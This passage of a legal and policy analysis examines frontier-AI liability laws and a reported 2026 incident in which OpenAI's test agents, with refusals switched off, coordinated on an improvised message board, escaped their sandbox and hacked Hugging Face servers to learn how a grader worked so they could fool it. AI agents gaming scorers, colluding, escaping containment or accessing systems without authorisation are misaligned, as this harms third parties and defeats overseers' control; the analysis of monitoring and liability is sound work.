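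The amended Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies much of SB 53. Under both laws, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, reduces that risk and uses outside evaluators. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to a single incident larger than the threshold in the table. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

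HSE's criterion for major accidents also starts at 50 deaths, but it adds a frequency of once in 5,000 years. The American definition uses the word "material" instead of a frequency. It also leaves out harm that happens to one person at a time, so if a chatbot contributed to a thousand separate suicides, none of them would count as a catastrophic incident.

New York kept one way to strengthen its law. Cooley notes that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules, while SB 53 gives its administering agency no similar power. The office may consider further reporting requirements, but it probably could not bring back a ban that the legislature removed.

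### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 may have had its first test in February 2026, a month after it took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The framework requires safeguards to stop such models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

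Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI denied breaking the law. The company argued that the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods. It believed the model lacked this ability but admitted it had no definitive test for it. It also called its framework's wording "ambiguous". The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the rankings for autonomous tasks, and that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

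The complaint shows the advantage of making developers publish their plans. The Midas Project compared what OpenAI had promised with what it reported doing, and made its allegation within days of the release. It did not have to estimate the probability of a disaster or wait for an injury, which a negligence claim would have required.

But the dispute was about the meaning of a sentence in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI kept its promise under its own reading and broke it under the Midas Project's, regardless of whether releasing the model was reckless or the missing safeguards would have achieved anything. A competitor that had never promised such safeguards could have released the same model without breaking any promise. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said the law's minimum was to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Under SB 1047,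 a court would also have considered the quality of the plan.

Replacing "unreasonable" with the developer's own plan also moved the vagueness into a document that the developer writes and is the first to interpret. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and a similar rule for safety frameworks would give developers a reason to write clearly. SB 53 is more lenient than such a rule. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, late amendments exempted false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

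### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Hawley notes that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car and asks, "Why should AI be treated any differently?" The bill would classify every AI system as a product, so courts would not have to decide that question themselves, as the court in Garcia's case did.

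Under the bill, a developer could be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse. Liability on the last ground would be strict, so a developer could not defend itself by showing that it had taken "all possible care". A claimant alleging careless design would usually have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed, as under the Third Restatement. The bill does not clearly extend this requirement to the strict ground, so courts would have to decide whether it applies.

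As an exception, a claimant can challenge a "manifestly unreasonable" design without showing a safer one. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the bill does not expressly define the term. The exception could matter for a model that is too dangerous to release and that nobody knows how to fix. But a jury would then face the same problem as in the swimming pool case, and would have to judge the whole product, including all its good uses.

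If a developer does not specify an intended use for its product, the bill sensibly has the court infer one from the target market and how the developer distributed the product. The intended use matters when another company deploys the model, because that company takes on the developer's liability if its intentional misuse of the model causes harm. A developer that advertises its model for nearly everything would find it hard to call any lawful use a misuse.

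Breaking a safety statute would also make a product defective with respect to the risks the statute was meant to reduce. If courts counted SB 53 as such a statute, a developer that ignored its own framework could owe victims damages far larger than a $1 million fine. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that some senators from both parties want to go further, with criminal as well as civil liability when people misuse advanced models.

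### Federal proposals and the word "imminent"

In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would restore an outside judgement about how much risk is acceptable. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the largest developers would have to hire a federally licensed verifier to assess whether they achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". "Acceptable" is no more precise than "unreasonable", but the verifier would apply it before an accident and with access to unredacted material. This is close to the independent checking that Ramakrishnan recommends. A verifier that the developer hires may not be entirely neutral, so the value of its assessment would depend heavily on how strictly the government licensed it.

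The Commerce Secretary could also suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*. The U.S. House's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines such a risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this requires only the risk to be present or impending, so the harm itself could be years away.

Anthropic circulated a different draft in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. Under this draft, the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and came from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Its harm thresholds are the same as California's. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which could halt the model for 45 days, according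 to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026).

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would decide "without deference" to the department or outside evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

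Requiring that a risk be imminent could exclude some of the worst risks. Suppose a developer is about to publish the weights of a model that can help novices make a dangerous virus, and analysts think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that someone will use it to kill a million people. The expected toll is a thousand deaths a year, which is surely unreasonable. But if nobody knows of a plot, a judge could easily find that no catastrophe is imminent. By the time a catastrophe is imminent, the attackers will have their own copy of the model, so blocking it will achieve little.

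A reasonable argument for involving a court is that officials might otherwise block a model for political reasons. Hashim thinks Anthropic had this in mind after its own treatment by a "capricious executive branch". But a court can restrain officials without requiring them to show that disaster is close. In the Benzene case, the justices wanted OSHA to show that a significant risk was more likely than not, even though workers' cancers might have been decades away.

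Both federal proposals would override state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) described the broader draft from which the FRONTIER Act developed as the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it harmful on balance because it would override so much state law. Overriding state law is a bigger problem in Anthropic's draft because, as Hashim notes, it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. If the standard proved too weak, only Congress could strengthen it.

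Anthropic had previously asked for more. When it endorsed SB 53, it wrote that regulators should be able to "update rules as needed", and Quartz (2026) reported in June that the company wanted the government to have legal authority to block or delay dangerous deployments. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records that Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, replied to critics that the draft did not include everything Anthropic would like to see in law. Anthropic called the draft's wording on state laws "not precise enough" and has promised to rewrite it.

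## The break-in at Hugging Face, judged by each standard

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. Nobody has reported injuries, or losses anywhere near the billion dollars that would count as a catastrophe under California and New York law. But investigators have documented the incident in detail, so we can ask what each legal standard would have required of OpenAI. No court has decided these questions, so the answers here are analysis.

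### What happened in July

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI (2026) said it had switched off the safeguards that make its public models refuse such work so that it could see the most the models could do. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, played a smaller part.

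The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a board they had improvised, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scorer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the scorer didn't make the check that the agents were trying to get around, so their effort gained them nothing.

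The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI did not know about the intrusion for roughly a week. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether its own data was affected (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On 20 July OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents.

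### What California pleaded

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute but does not mention negligence or product liability. Florida's June suit over ChatGPT included two counts of negligence and two of product liability, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*, but ChatGPT is a product OpenAI has released.

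The complaint alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure, closely monitored tests, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes Bonta's summary, "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards".

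The state wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also wants each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The total per defendant would be $200,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI, if each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, but $2.5 billion if each of a million misled users did.

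The nuisance claim doesn't require a sale or a customer. In California, a public nuisance must be a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, and courts decide what is unreasonable largely by weighing the gravity of the harm against the usefulness of the conduct. So the state will still have to argue about risks and benefits, and to show that OpenAI's testing threatens the public and not only the company affected in July.

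OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified. The facts partly support this. Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed, in the weeks after the attack, that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. But it is a weak legal defence because a whole industry can be careless, as Hand reasoned in the case of the tugs without working radios. Four nonprofit groups have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same facts. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together, and alleges that none of them has a reliable way to control its systems.

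### A model that nobody sold

Product liability probably does not apply to most of the break-in. In America, strict liability falls on companies that sell or otherwise commercially distribute a product, and OpenAI did neither with its research model. Hugging Face was neither a customer for the model nor a bystander to someone else's use of it.

Ramakrishnan lists other gaps of this kind. Product liability may not cover a stolen model, or one that its developer only stores, shares privately, or uses internally. A model can be most dangerous in these situations, because the developer may not yet have added safeguards.

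A legal claim over GPT-5.6 Sol would be slightly stronger, because OpenAI does distribute it. But the agents in the test were not running the version that customers get. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked computer infrastructure in this kind of test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI could therefore argue that the product it sells has a different and much safer design.

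Europe's new directive would not help Hugging Face either, because it covers only newer products and companies can't claim under it. If a similar attack next year wiped a student's dissertation from the site, the student could in principle claim for the lost data, but the developer could reply that it had never released the model in Europe.

We could still treat the test environment as the "design" and compare it with one that had better monitoring or no outside connection, but that is really a question about negligence. Ramakrishnan makes the same argument about testing in general.

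### What OpenAI could foresee

Negligence law usually requires a defendant to foresee only the general kind of harm, which here was an agent breaking out of the test and into somebody else's computers. "Foreseeable" could also be read more narrowly, to mean that OpenAI should have predicted 700 agents working together against Hugging Face. Few people would have predicted that. One of the independent investigators wrote a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

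OpenAI had plenty of warning about that. Researchers had known for a decade that AI systems cheat to raise their scores, and OpenAI illustrates the point with an old game-playing agent that went round in circles collecting rewards instead of finishing a boat race. Then there were the events of the preceding weeks:

- In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
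- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to agents using a message board, but decided that the test did not need to stop.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team fixed some of the flaws and rebuilt the service, and testing resumed.

OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July problem did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents' communication mattered. Even if this is true, it is a weak defence, because American law generally treats what employees learn in their jobs as known to the company. A company that doesn't pass warnings to the people who need them may also be careless for that reason alone. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

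If Hugging Face sued, it would also have to name a precaution that OpenAI should have taken. Leaving the normal safeguards on is a poor candidate, because the test was meant to measure what the models could do without them. Better candidates are stopping after the June alert and giving agents an acceptable way to abandon an impossible task. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident.

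Monitoring is probably the best candidate. OpenAI already had software that read its models' written reasoning and flagged misbehaviour. It used this on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. The Hand formula shows how much the warnings matter. Suppose, with invented figures, that monitoring the test would cost $100,000, that a break-in does $5 million of harm, and that monitoring prevents four break-ins in five. Before May, a sensible person might have put the chance of a break-in at 1 in 200. Monitoring would then avoid

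*0.8 × 0.005 × $5 million = $20,000*

of expected harm, and OpenAI could leave it out. After the warnings, the same person might say 1 in 10. Monitoring now avoids $400,000, so OpenAI has to do it.

OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have caught the relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may not be enough for a claimant, who must prove that the missing precaution would probably have worked, because OpenAI improved those monitors after the incident using what it learned. The monitors it had in early July might have missed the activity, and a court would want to see that older version tested on the records.

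There is little public evidence about how much care OpenAI took. Wijk and colleagues spent a total of six days at OpenAI and read over a thousand transcripts, but they studied the agents and not the company's own detection and response, so nearly all of the evidence comes from OpenAI itself. In August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the incident, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). California alleges that OpenAI has since answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

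Even a strong case on carelessness might not win damages. Negligence law protects people much better against injury and property damage than against purely financial loss. In 2019 California's supreme court refused to let businesses near a leaking gas storage site recover lost income, because the leak had not injured anyone at those businesses or damaged their property. OpenAI would surely cite that case, since Hugging Face's main losses may be staff time spent investigating and cleaning up. Hugging Face may also not want to sue, and a claim it never brings would deter nobody. Its chief executive publicly thanked OpenAI for its cooperation.

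### What OpenAI would have had to show before the test

The British duty to make risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) would not have applied, because the 1974 Act covers work in Britain and protects health and safety, not a company's data. If the Act had covered a test like this one, OpenAI would have had to justify the test before starting it and prove afterwards that it could not reasonably have done more to reduce the risk.

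An inspector would begin with good practice. People who study live computer viruses commonly keep them on machines with no route to the internet. OpenAI's test machines had a limited connection so that the models could install software, and the agents exploited it. Because HSE prefers removing a hazard to controlling it, OpenAI would have had to explain why it could not copy the necessary software onto the machines beforehand and remove the connection. There may be a good answer, since the models might need thousands of different packages.

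The inspector would then ask what happened if the barrier failed. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If each agent, working alone, had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out, we would expect about ten of every 10,000 to escape. If those ten could leave messages for the other 9,990, the others would no longer need to find the way out themselves. The message board was the kind of common cause that worries British nuclear inspectors, and OpenAI's staff had seen agents using one six weeks before.

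So OpenAI would also have had to show that somebody would notice an escape and stop it in time, which it could hardly have done without monitoring the test. In the example above, a disproportion factor of 10 turns $20,000 of expected benefit into $200,000, which is more than monitoring costs. OpenAI would therefore have had a duty to monitor the test even in April, before anyone saw a warning.

OpenAI's best argument for going ahead is that the tests show which safeguards a model needs before it is released to the public. This justifies switching off refusals during the test, but not leaving the monitors off, because software that reads an agent's reasoning and alerts a human need not change what the test measures.

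OpenAI's later fixes suggest what a careful plan would have contained. The company now requires monitoring when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These measures were expensive, and in August OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. But much of the expense came from stopping work already under way, and monitoring one set of tests in July would presumably have cost far less.

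### The research exemption in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act seems at first to exclude the incident, because Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The research model never reached the market, and the incident happened during a test.

Article 55 supports the opposite argument, because it requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks including those that "may stem from the development" of a model, as well as from its release and use. If the exemption covered everything that happens before release, the word "development" would add almost nothing. One way to reconcile the two articles is that the duty begins once a developer intends to release a model, or has released it, and then covers how the developer built it. That reading would apply to a dangerous test of a future product,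 but not to a test of a model the developer means to keep to itself.

The research model would then probably be exempt. GPT-5.6 Sol might not be if it was already on the European market when the test began, because the exemption covers only work done before a model goes on the market. A court would have to decide whether Sol's smaller part in the attack was enough to bring the incident within the Act.

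Article 2(8) also has its own exception, for testing in real-world conditions. The agents' escape into the real world probably does not count as such testing. The Act defines real-world testing as a trial that takes place outside a laboratory to gather data, and OpenAI was trying to keep its agents inside a laboratory.

Read literally, the Act would cover the model when OpenAI sold it with safeguards but exempt the same model when OpenAI ran it without them. Lawmakers had good reasons to exempt research, since most experiments endanger nobody and a university should not need a compliance department to train a small model. Those reasons are much weaker for tens of thousands of agents skilled at breaking into computers.

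Even if the Act applies, it may not settle whether the risk was acceptable, because OpenAI could have started the test while meeting the limit it set for itself under the Code of Practice. Timing is also a problem, since the Commission's enforcement powers began about three weeks after the break-in.

### Who accessed Hugging Face's computers

A person who did what the agents did would probably have committed a crime. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. But it is not clear that any person did so here.

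On 4 August 2026 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, lifted a preliminary order that Amazon had won against the AI company Perplexity. The order was meant to stop Perplexity's agent from using Amazon's website on behalf of customers. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that, on the facts before the court, the user, not the AI tool, "accesses" the site. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) adds that the ruling also covered Amazon's claim under California's own hacking law.

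In that case, a customer had asked for the visit, but nobody at OpenAI asked the agents to access Hugging Face. If the "user" is whoever gives the agent its task, the closest match is OpenAI, whose staff told the agents to attack only certain test programs. A prosecutor would have to show that OpenAI meant to access Hugging Face's servers, but OpenAI did not know about the attack for a week. If, legally, only people can access a computer, and no person meant to access those servers, there may be nobody to punish under the hacking laws.

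The agents' behaviour is easier to judge by the standard of the reasonable person. A security tester hired to attack one system should not break into another, and everyone in that trade knows it. The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds, and a few declined to take part. But we can't sue or imprison an agent, so breaching the standard has legal consequences only if some other rule makes OpenAI liable for what its agents did.

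### Answers before the test and after it

The table sets out how clear an answer each standard gives about OpenAI's conduct. California's own claims are in the third row.

| Standard | Before the test began | After the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| ALARP, if it applied | Clear: monitor the test or do not start it | Clear: OpenAI must prove that it could not reasonably have done more |
| Negligence | Uncertain at first, fairly clear after the warnings | Probably careless, but Hugging Face may not recover its losses |
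| Public nuisance and unfair competition | None, beyond keeping promises to the public | A court can give one |
| Product liability | None | None for the research model, doubtful for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| EU AI Act | None while its scope is in dispute | Possible, if a court reads the exemption narrowly |
| Hacking law | Clear for people, unclear for agents | Probably none |

ALARP works well here partly because the case is easy. The missing precaution was cheap, and OpenAI already had the software. The case would be harder if OpenAI had monitored the test and the agents had still got out too fast for anyone to stop them. An inspector would then have to decide how strong the barriers should have been against a model whose skill at breaking barriers OpenAI was still trying to measure. Nobody could have reliably quantified that skill before the test, and some of the evidence would have had to come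 from running it.
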